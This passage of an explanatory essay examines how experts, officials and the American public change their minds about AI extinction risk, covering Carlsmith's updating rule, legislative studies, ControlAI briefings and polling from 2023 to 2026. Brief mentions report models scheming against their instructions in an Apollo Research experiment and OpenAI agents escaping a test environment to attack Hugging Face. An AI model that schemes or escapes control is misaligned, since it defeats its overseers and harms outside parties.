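0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

Under this rule, the direction of the change can still be predictable. The person has an 80% chance of becoming more worried, by 8 points, and a 20% chance of becoming less worried, by 32 points. Each contributes 6.4 points to the average in opposite directions, so the two cancel out.

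Suppose the same person says 10% today. Even if a disappointing GPT-6 would lower their estimate to zero, the 80% chance of ending up at 50% means their estimate today should be at least 40%. Carlsmith shows the inconsistency with a bet. Someone who expects a scary-smart GPT-6 to leave them at only 20% would agree now that, if it appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. When it appears and they find themselves at 50%, they have to sell the ticket for $30 even though they now value it at $50.

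Some people who doubt the risk can reasonably expect to become more worried for a while. If there is an 80% chance that a boat is heading toward a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, their chance of dying is 8%. If they pass the place where a "No waterfall" sign would have been and see no sign, it rises to 10%. To go from 8% to 50%, they would need to learn something about the waterfall's size, not just that it exists. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position.

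Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that developers would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Those estimates implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed, and he realized that he would be much more frightened than that if he were looking at one. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the overall risk. He had accepted the argument intellectually but not at a gut level, much as Bengio describes his own response to Russell's book.

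Neither Bengio nor Hinton had published the probabilities needed to show that he broke the rule. A large change of mind is reasonable after a large surprise, and Bengio says that ChatGPT's mastery of language was completely unexpected. But in 2018 he had also told Ford that breakthroughs in speech recognition, computer vision, image captioning, translation and the game of Go had surprised him and his colleagues. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by how fast progress is should start to expect faster progress. Hinton, however, told PBS that AI for reading medical scans was arriving slightly more slowly than he had expected.

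A clear breach of the rule would show that the person had failed to use information they already had, or that something other than evidence later changed their mind. It would not show which of their two opinions was wrong. Carlsmith uses fear of flying as an example of a change not driven by evidence. Someone with a phobia can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to think so now. He generally trusts his future self more about AI, because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment call. He also says that people's probabilities are too rough for the rule to be applied strictly, and that anyone whose old estimate now looks foolish should say "oops" and change it.

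The rule also applies to people waiting for their colleagues. Someone who says they will take AI risk seriously once a leading journal publishes the argument, and gives that a 10% chance, should already take the risk somewhat seriously. LeCun could answer that he expects a real design for advanced AI to *reassure* him, because engineers will then see how to make it safe. That answer is consistent, but it commits him to becoming more worried if a design appears and the safeguards prove hard to build.

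## How officials respond: emails, briefings and party lines

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun could each say what they thought about AI risk, but politicians have to consider their parties, voters and colleagues. An official's private belief, public position and vote can therefore have different causes. A senator might privately think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, say nothing because she is afraid of sounding like a crank, and vote for an AI safety bill because her party leader asked her to. If a good argument had convinced her of this risk, neither her speeches nor her vote would show it. Another senator might sign a warning about extinction as a favor to a friend.

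### Stories and fact sheets by email

In the largest experiment on officials and AI, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. The study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each email emphasized either technological competition or ethics and invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

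An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so for every 100 offices that engaged with a control email, about 134 would engage with a story and 128 with expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well. Legislators also engaged as much with emails about ethics as with emails about competition.

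In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff call the stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured only attention and didn't check whether opinions of AI changed. A legislator may click on a story because it worries her or because she expects to disagree with it, and in many offices an aide probably did the clicking. The control emails also linked only to an organization's home page, which may attract fewer clicks than a fact sheet or a news story, whatever the sheet or story contains.

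The equal results for stories and expert information don't count against the argument-quality account either. One wrongful arrest shows that facial recognition can fail with serious consequences, so a legislator who takes that story seriously is responding to evidence. To test whether legislators notice quality, Schiff and Schiff would have needed a dummy argument for comparison.

The type of office may matter more here than what it reads. Offices engaged more in states with little experience of AI policy and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. An argument about AI risk may therefore fail with many officials because nobody in the office has time to read it. Stories can help with that problem on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials on substance use, but the researchers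 wrote only to legislators who already championed the issue.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Opinions can also change when nobody supplies an argument. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT. They put the same questions, including whether the government should regulate AI, to 504 officials in May and June 2023.

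| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

The share of Republicans who did not support regulation fell by 25 percentage points, from 57% to 32%, while the share of Democrats fell by 9 points, from 25% to 16%. More Republicans were unsupportive to begin with, so the proportional declines were closer, at a little under half for Republicans and about a third for Democrats. The difference between the parties' changes was not statistically significant, so the two groups may have responded in much the same way, like the Republicans and Democrats who read Rand Paul's article on the flat tax.

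The two surveys sampled different people, so they cannot show that any individual changed their mind. Party makeup does not explain the rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans (59%, compared with 55%), which should have lowered support. The samples may have differed in other ways, such as participants' interest in AI.

Officials' support for regulation rose after they used ChatGPT or read about it, but their beliefs about what AI would do apparently stayed the same. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 on jobs, surveillance, misinformation, democracy, the risk of a great-power war and other matters, and found no significant change in any of these expectations. If ChatGPT had persuaded officials by giving them evidence, their expectations should have changed too.

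This looks like a change in the climate of opinion. By mid-2023 politicians and scientists were widely discussing AI regulation, and a county commissioner could support it without having to explain what it was. A Republican who had heard prominent Republicans call for rules might also have taken a cue from them.

But there are other explanations. Officials may have expected the same effects but become surer of them or come to expect them sooner, and the questions would not have measured either change. Many were already pessimistic when the surveys began. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. "AI" may also have meant something different to them in 2023, after they had seen a chatbot write a speech.

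A change in support for regulation was also easier to detect than a change in expectations, because every official answered the question about regulation but saw only about half or two-thirds of the questions on AI's effects. Changes in support for specific policies were even harder to detect, because each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, leaving about 170 answers per policy in each year. Support for these policies did not change significantly either.

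The second survey happened to be under way in late May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the statement on extinction. Comparing officials who answered just before it with those who answered just after would test whether the experts' warning affected them, but only roughly, because the survey did not ask about extinction and most local officials may not have heard of the statement. More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

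### How AI becomes a party issue

Officials who know little about a subject often look to their party, but in the early years of AI policy the parties had given them no position to follow. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four things that can divide the parties over a new issue: how politicians define the problem, what remedy they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing area of policy the issue falls into.

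| Trigger | Less divisive | More divisive |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Nobody can see how an AI system reaches its decisions | AI makes racial discrimination worse |
| Remedy | Telling people about AI and asking for their consent | Formal regulation and a larger role for government |
| Participants | Academics, or established businesses that AI threatens | Business groups against civil rights groups |
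| Area of policy | Government use of AI in general | Policing, criminal justice or defense |

In Idaho in 2019, a Republican named Chaney proposed a law on algorithms that help courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The first version required proof that the algorithms were free of racial bias. Opponents replied that the bias was speculative and that the existing bail system was visibly unfair. Chaney then dropped this requirement and argued instead that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature passed the new version unanimously.

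Chaney's opponents could vote to make the algorithms public while still believing they were unbiased, so their votes show that they agreed with him on a remedy, but not necessarily about the danger. Evidence may also have helped. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Medicaid decisions that Idaho had made with the help of algorithms, and this interested legislators who had earlier opposed regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a powerful group whose members insure bail bonds, also supported the bill, and its director helped draft it. Its members would lose business if algorithms led courts to release more people without bail. This gave the director an obvious motive for criticizing the algorithms, but it doesn't mean his criticism was wrong.

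In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against this stronger remedy, although it had no enforcement provisions.

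The sharpest contrast was between two Colorado bills. In 2021 a bill on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing divided the legislature along party lines. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for large changes, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics testified. In 2022 some of that bill's most outspoken opponents supported a facial recognition bill that paused purchases by police and schools. Six academics testified, all in favor, and only two witnesses opposed it. The two bills differed in all four ways that Jacobson and colleagues list, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

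On this account, AI policy avoided party conflict at first because it was loosely defined. It had no established lobbies and no obvious place among existing disputes, so supporters of a bill could choose the definition and the policy area that divided people least. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the parties reached some of this agreement for conflicting reasons. Democrats may have accepted weak rules as a first step, while Republicans accepted them to avoid stronger ones.

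The survey supports this suspicion. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something easy to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to something looser, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Hatz and colleagues also found that the parties differed more over policies than over AI's likely effects. A party-line vote on an AI bill is therefore poor evidence that the two parties disagree about the danger.

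These findings are tentative. Only about 2% of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part. The cases include only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of party conflict. None of the laws concerned extinction or loss of control.

The AI risk argument might be less divisive than the argument about racial bias, because human extinction isn't one party's issue and the danger is new. But people usually use it to support strict regulation, which gives officials who dislike regulation a motive to find fault with the premises. Researchers could test for this by giving legislators the same argument with different remedies, such as a licensing system or more money for military research on AI control. If Republicans found the premises more convincing with one remedy than with another, that would suggest their opinion of the remedy was influencing their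 judgment of the danger.

Public statements on AI by members of Congress show only limited division between the parties so far. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used one language model to search for every member's statements on AI and another to score them. Awareness of human-level AI was uncommon and did not differ clearly by party, while concern about existential risk divided the parties only at the extremes. The scores are rough, as the author admits, and the search found nothing substantial from 151 members, who may have had no opinion or preferred not to share one.

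### Briefing the British Parliament

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has tried to persuade politicians face to face. Its policy advisor Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, including members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that one in three later supported the campaign publicly.

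Most of them had few existing beliefs about AI to give up. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll, just 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Politicians who know so little should be easier to persuade, with good or bad arguments, than Field's experts or the skeptical forecasters.

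García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner doesn't have the authority to answer convincingly. She begins instead with the 2023 statement on extinction and hands over the list of people who signed it. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She then explains, as Soares did at Harvard, that developers grow AI systems, and describes an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which models schemed against their instructions.

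The list of names is both an elite cue and evidence. Some parliamentarians object that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, which would make their warnings as uninformative as a publicist's. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in equity to speak out. Both sides are reasoning about how far to trust a source.

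Other objections came from unstated beliefs. One parliamentarian said that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Someone who believes this can accept everything about unintended goals and still see no reason to worry, so they would have to drop the belief before the argument could persuade them. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Most people will admit that they don't, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a board would let its company cause a catastrophe. A staff member had a different objection, telling García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones.

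By May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, about 9% of UK parliamentarians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports that about 48.5% of the parliamentarians who had a meeting and had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. The writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

A signature shows less about belief than these figures suggest. The statement has three parts:

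- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialized AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

The first part of the statement only reports what others have said, so it is true whatever one thinks of the danger. A parliamentarian who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign the whole statement out of concern about cyberattacks. García Martínez asks people to take a public position, which is what a campaign needs, but she did not measure their p(doom) before or after the briefing.

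There was also no comparison group. People who accept a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation. Some might have signed after an email alone, and lgonza reports that a few did sign without a meeting. The comparison with eight other British campaigns suggests that ControlAI gained supporters quickly for its size, but it doesn't show whether ControlAI's arguments persuaded them.

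Researchers can use comparison groups in a legislature. On a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on 16 real bills, randomly assigning who received which information. According to the podcast's summary of the research, legislators follow their best-informed colleagues and respond when those colleagues change their minds. ControlAI could run a similar experiment by sending its statement to every parliamentarian on a list and offering a briefing to a random half.

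If Zelizer's finding holds in Britain, a good argument could change many positions after persuading only a few people. ControlAI is relying on something like this. García Martínez writes in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) that support builds slowly at first, then spreads as parliamentarians learn from one another. When the campaign began, staff members and MPs told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 people had. Those early advisers may have misjudged their colleagues, or each new signature may have made the next less embarrassing.

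The share who signed after a meeting rose from a third to almost a half. A more favorable climate of opinion could explain the rise, but so could the year García Martínez had had to improve her presentation, the growing capability of AI systems, or differences in how the two figures count meetings. She found that a parliamentarian's party made less difference to a meeting than personal background, such as having studied computer science or having a child who works in technology. This suggests that AI risk had not yet become a party issue at Westminster, though she met only people willing to meet her.

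### What officials believe, say and vote for

Surveys are a better guide than signatures to what officials privately believe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of 111 American national security professionals, including current and former officials, military officers and outside experts. A majority thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or exceeded the most they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Most also expected something like human-level AI within a few years, according to the institute staff's discussion of the results.

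Jacobson and colleagues note that Vice President JD Vance took a very different public line at the Paris AI summit in 2025, where he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. The contrast doesn't show that anyone was hiding their views, because Vance was not in the survey. The 111 people surveyed were also not a random sample. Nearly all had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. Still, a government's official line may be a poor guide to what people who work on national security think.

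Ministers have particularly little freedom to say what they believe. In February 2026, Baroness Berger asked the British government when it expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied that there was "considerable debate" and that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He was speaking for the government, so his answer is little evidence of his own opinion. Berger was not speaking for the government, and in July she told Fortune (2026) that companies were racing toward a technology they admitted could threaten humanity's existence.

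Even when politicians speak more openly, they may be worried about different things. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April discussion in which members of a congressional subcommittee shared their fears about AI. One was afraid that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images of real people. A third feared that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because the system judged it immoral. Only the last fear resembles a loss of control, but a survey question about whether legislators were "concerned about AI" would count all three alike.

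Votes are even harder to interpret. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure that would have penalized states for regulating AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that 17 Republican governors, along with state legislators and attorneys general from both parties, had opposed the measure. A senator could have voted with the majority to protect her state's powers, without considering AI risk. Similarly, Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57% of congressional aides preferred a mixture of federal and state rules, which is an opinion about who should regulate AI rather than how dangerous it is.

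For a study discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues collected individual legislators' votes on 181 state AI bills up to 2022. Jacobson and colleagues cite this line of research as a sign that party and ideology were becoming more important in AI policy. Votes can't show whether legislators' beliefs about AI were also dividing, because a party can change how its members vote without changing what they think. Events can also bring the parties back together. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September 2026, members of both parties were proposing new rules after several cyber incidents.

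ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have had few votes that would test their commitment. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says that bills from individual members rarely become law. In March 2026, Sobel also proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. A vote would show how many signatories of ControlAI's statement would support such powers against the wishes of their party leaders, which would be politically riskier than signing was.

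## American opinion from 2023 to 2026

The AI risk argument has hardly changed since 2023, but the evidence for its premises, the people making it and the parties' positions on AI have all changed. These years are therefore a natural experiment in what changes opinion. If evidence mattered most, liberals and conservatives should have moved in much the same direction, but if elite cues mattered most, each group should have followed the elites on its own side. Too much changed at once to separate these effects cleanly, but pollsters repeated some questions often enough to show whose opinions changed and roughly when.

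### Liberals became more worried

YouGov, a polling company, regularly asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figure for liberals had risen to 61%, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed, at 44%.

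Concern among all adults did not rise steadily in between.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| End of 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 people the question soon after the open letter of March 2023 that Bengio signed. A smaller share were concerned when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and the share kept falling through 2024, according to YouGov (2024) and MarketingProfs. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found little change in March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found a six-point rise by late June. Those two polls each had about 1,100 respondents, so this rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

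The decline up to the end of 2024 is hard to explain by argument quality. AI systems were improving quickly, which should have made the premise about very capable AI more believable, yet fewer people worried about extinction. In April 2023, 60% of people under 30 were concerned, twice the share among those 65 and older. By March 2025, only 27% were, compared with 35% of the oldest group. Using chatbots may have reassured young adults, although in 2023 YouGov found more concern among frequent users of AI tools (63%) than among people who never used them (37%). The subject may also have become less prominent after the open letters of spring 2023.

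Neither party was clearly more worried than the other in 2023 or early 2025. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought in August 2023 that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. In March 2025, 38% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race. A year later, YouGov asked the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. This gap opened before the incidents and warnings of summer and fall 2026, unless the change in wording caused it.

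### From 22% to 73%

Pollsters asked about extinction in many ways in 2026, and the answers differ enormously.

| What people said | When in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence | May 29–June 1 | 22% |
| AI is likely to drive humanity extinct (registered voters) | Late May and early June | 27% |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | October | 33% |
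| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | September 13–15 | 63% |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Published September 30 | 73% |

The lowest figure comes from YouGov (2026), which showed people a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky without naming him. The second lowest comes from The Argument, whose headline figure of 25% excludes voters who also ranked AI among their top two issues. The third comes from a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 63% comes from Public First's poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

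These answers are compatible. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% could call the risk moderate, feel somewhat concerned, and still deny that extinction is likely or that everyone will die. So a report that "most Americans" fear extinction and a report that few do can both be accurate.

People also readily say they are concerned. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. More people were concerned about AI ending it (46%) than about it ending at all (43%), which makes little sense if both answers measure the same worry. But the answers about AI depend less on the wording of the question than this suggests. The first April poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. In the second, YouGov removed that phrase, let people say extinction from AI was impossible,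 and listed eight other dangers, but still found that 46% were concerned.

### Ideology, party and vote

Politico's poll seems to contradict YouGov's series. YouGov found a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives, while Politico found that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, a 10-point gap.

The gap between Harris and Trump voters stays about the same when "moderate risk" answers are excluded. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters answered "significant" or "almost certain", and 17% of each group answered "almost certain". These results don't support the idea that "moderate risk" is so easy to agree with that it hides differences among people who take the danger more seriously.

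A better explanation is that many Harris voters are not liberals and many Trump voters are not conservatives. Suppose that Harris voters are 60% liberal, 35% moderate and 5% conservative, while Trump voters are 5% liberal, 30% moderate and 65% conservative. (These shares are invented, but plausible.) If moderates fall halfway between the other two groups on YouGov's question, at 52.5%, the share concerned is:

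Harris voters: 0.60 × 61% + 0.35 × 52.5% + 0.05 × 44% = 57.2%

Trump voters: 0.05 × 61% + 0.30 × 52.5% + 0.65 × 44% = 47.4%

The gap is now 9.8 points, almost exactly what Politico found. The two polls could therefore be describing the same country.

How partisan AI risk looks still depends on the wording of the question. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But when another survey, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked people a year earlier to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. Democrats had fewer choices left for AI because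 56% of them picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Other surveys found little division by politics or demographics. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and views did not closely follow party or age. An analysis by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the differences in concern. Even YouGov's gap between liberals and conservatives is small by this measure. If the two groups were equal in size, political identity would explain only about 3% of the variation in their answers about extinction, so most of the disagreement is between people with the same politics.

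### Moving together, then apart

The clearest evidence of when the parties diverged comes from a question about AI in general. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

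| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT became famous, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The two groups responded to the same events in the same way, much like the readers of Coppock's articles and the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues. From 2023 to 2026, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, so overall concern did not change.

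The later pattern is much harder to explain by evidence alone, because people in both parties could see three years of progress in AI. Most of the change also came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely moved. People at the ideological extremes may be quicker to adopt their party's new position, or may care more about what their side thinks.

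Democrats have also become more pessimistic about several unrelated effects of AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans hardly changed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in 2026, up from about half the year before. Arguments about misaligned goals give no reason to expect more pollution, so liberals' growing fear of extinction looks like part of a broader turn against AI, similar to the general rise in worry that Scott Alexander suspected among his readers.

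But politics can also change how dangerous AI actually is. Someone who thinks regulation is the main safeguard against dangerous AI has a good reason to worry more when the president opposes regulation. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was just going to let AI companies "do whatever they want". A conservative who never expected regulation to help would not have this reason to worry more. Both could be responding sensibly to the same news, given their different prior beliefs about what government can do.

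### The events of 2026

Some of the events below gave people evidence about the premises, some were elite cues, and several were both.

| Event | When | Evidence or cue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Known by August | Evidence about unintended goals and failing safeguards |
| Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence | Early September | Mainly a cue |
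| Current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone | By mid-September | Both |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development | Mid-September, after the employees' warnings | Both |
| Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down and called warnings a "hoax" | September and October | Mainly a cue |
| Technology executives signed a "constitution" at the White House | September | A cue, and weak evidence about safeguards |

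None of these events can have started the rise in liberals' worry about AI. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that the share of liberals who were very or extremely worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 63% of liberal Democrats were concerned. The events of the summer and fall may have added to this worry or shifted it from general unease toward fear of extinction, but no poll asked the same question about extinction just before and just after any of them.

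The Hugging Face attack was the strongest evidence on the list, because it involved a real system pursuing its own course outside its makers' control. It does not seem to have changed what Americans expect from AI overall. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. This doesn't necessarily mean the evidence was unpersuasive, since most of Engagious's focus-group participants hadn't heard of the attack until someone described it to them in August. The poll question was also about daily life, and a person can find AI useful at work while believing that future AI might escape control.

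Anthropic's employees know more than outsiders about what AI companies are building, so their warnings were evidence. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to assess. His warning is more informative because he would lose money if AI companies stopped building better models, but a slowdown for everyone could also protect a leading company from its rivals. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman also postponed his company's stock-market listing beyond 2026, citing safety. Because the delay may cost OpenAI money, it is better evidence of what the company's leaders believe than a speech would be.

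About half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's participants had little or no trust in these leaders. A person can hold both views, believing that an executive is sincerely afraid but not trusting him with the technology. Such a person may find the warning doubly alarming, because it suggests that the danger is real and that the people creating it are not the right ones to contain it.

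Sanders is not an expert and has no special access to AI models, so his bill gave voters little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But from it, Democrats and progressives could learn the view of a politician many of them admire. The bill came too late to explain the gap between the parties, although it may have widened that gap.

Trump's response is the cue most likely to have changed opinion afterward. In a poll from early May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About three weeks later the figures were 71% and 66%. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans gave this answer. A fall among Republicans alone would be expected if Trump's supporters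 had followed him. But different organizations ran the polls, and the total hardly changed between early June (65%) and October (64%). A large fall among Republicans would probably have lowered the total unless other people had become more worried.

Many Republicans evidently did not follow him. Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44% wanted to pause development, compared with 58% of Harris voters. Majorities in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Conservatives were also hearing the opposite view from people they might trust. Elon Musk supported slower development, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon appeared with Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15.

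The effect of the White House accord is even less clear. It gives people some reason to worry less, because catastrophe becomes slightly less likely if the companies keep their promises. It also lets the president's supporters believe that he has dealt with the problem. The October polls were taken after the accord, but no earlier poll used the same questions, so they cannot show whether it reassured anyone.

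### How much was due to party cues?

Simple arithmetic shows why the polls cannot separate cues from evidence. Suppose that the evidence of these years changed concern by the same amount among liberals and conservatives, and that cues from their own side accounted for the rest. In YouGov's series:

liberals: effect of evidence + effect of liberal cues = +19 points

conservatives: effect of evidence + effect of conservative cues = −1 point

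Subtracting one line from the other shows that the effects of the cues differed by 20 points, but not how much the evidence changed concern. If the evidence raised concern by 19 points in both groups, liberal cues had no effect and conservative cues cancelled the whole rise. If the evidence had no effect, liberals were responding entirely to cues. Conservatives' steady 44% could therefore mean that they ignored the evidence, or that it alarmed them and their leaders reassured them. The polls also questioned different people each time, so concern among liberals could have risen without anyone changing their mind if some people who liked AI stopped calling themselves liberal.

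An experiment can solve this problem by assigning cues at random. YouGov did something close to this in April 2023, when it asked roughly 1,000 people whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% in a version of the question that gave no arguments, 61% in one that mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause, and 60% in one that also said critics thought the letter overstated the risks.

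Neither the technology leaders' support nor the critics' reply therefore made much difference. But with about 330 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points. It also named no politician, and in 2023 neither party had a clear position on a pause. The results might be quite different if one version named Trump and another named Sanders.

People can also agree with a statement more easily when they don't know who made it. In May and June 2026, YouGov polled people on two claims from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI without naming him, and people who disliked the pope agreed with the claims about as often as people who liked him. YouGov takes this as a sign that his ideas about AI are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy, but it didn't show the claims to any group with his name attached, which might have divided people. Half of Americans rejected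 Yudkowsky's claim, also without being told whose it was, so their rejection can't have been a reaction to him, though some may have recognized the title of his book.

### A forecast from 2023

A 2023 forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, predicted that frightening behavior by AI systems would help shift public opinion. Its example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose hostile replies to users had recently made headlines. The writer thought forceful, detailed arguments would not win the public over, and warned that AI risk could become as polarized as climate change. At the time, opinions were weak and did not follow party lines, so there was still a chance to prevent polarization.

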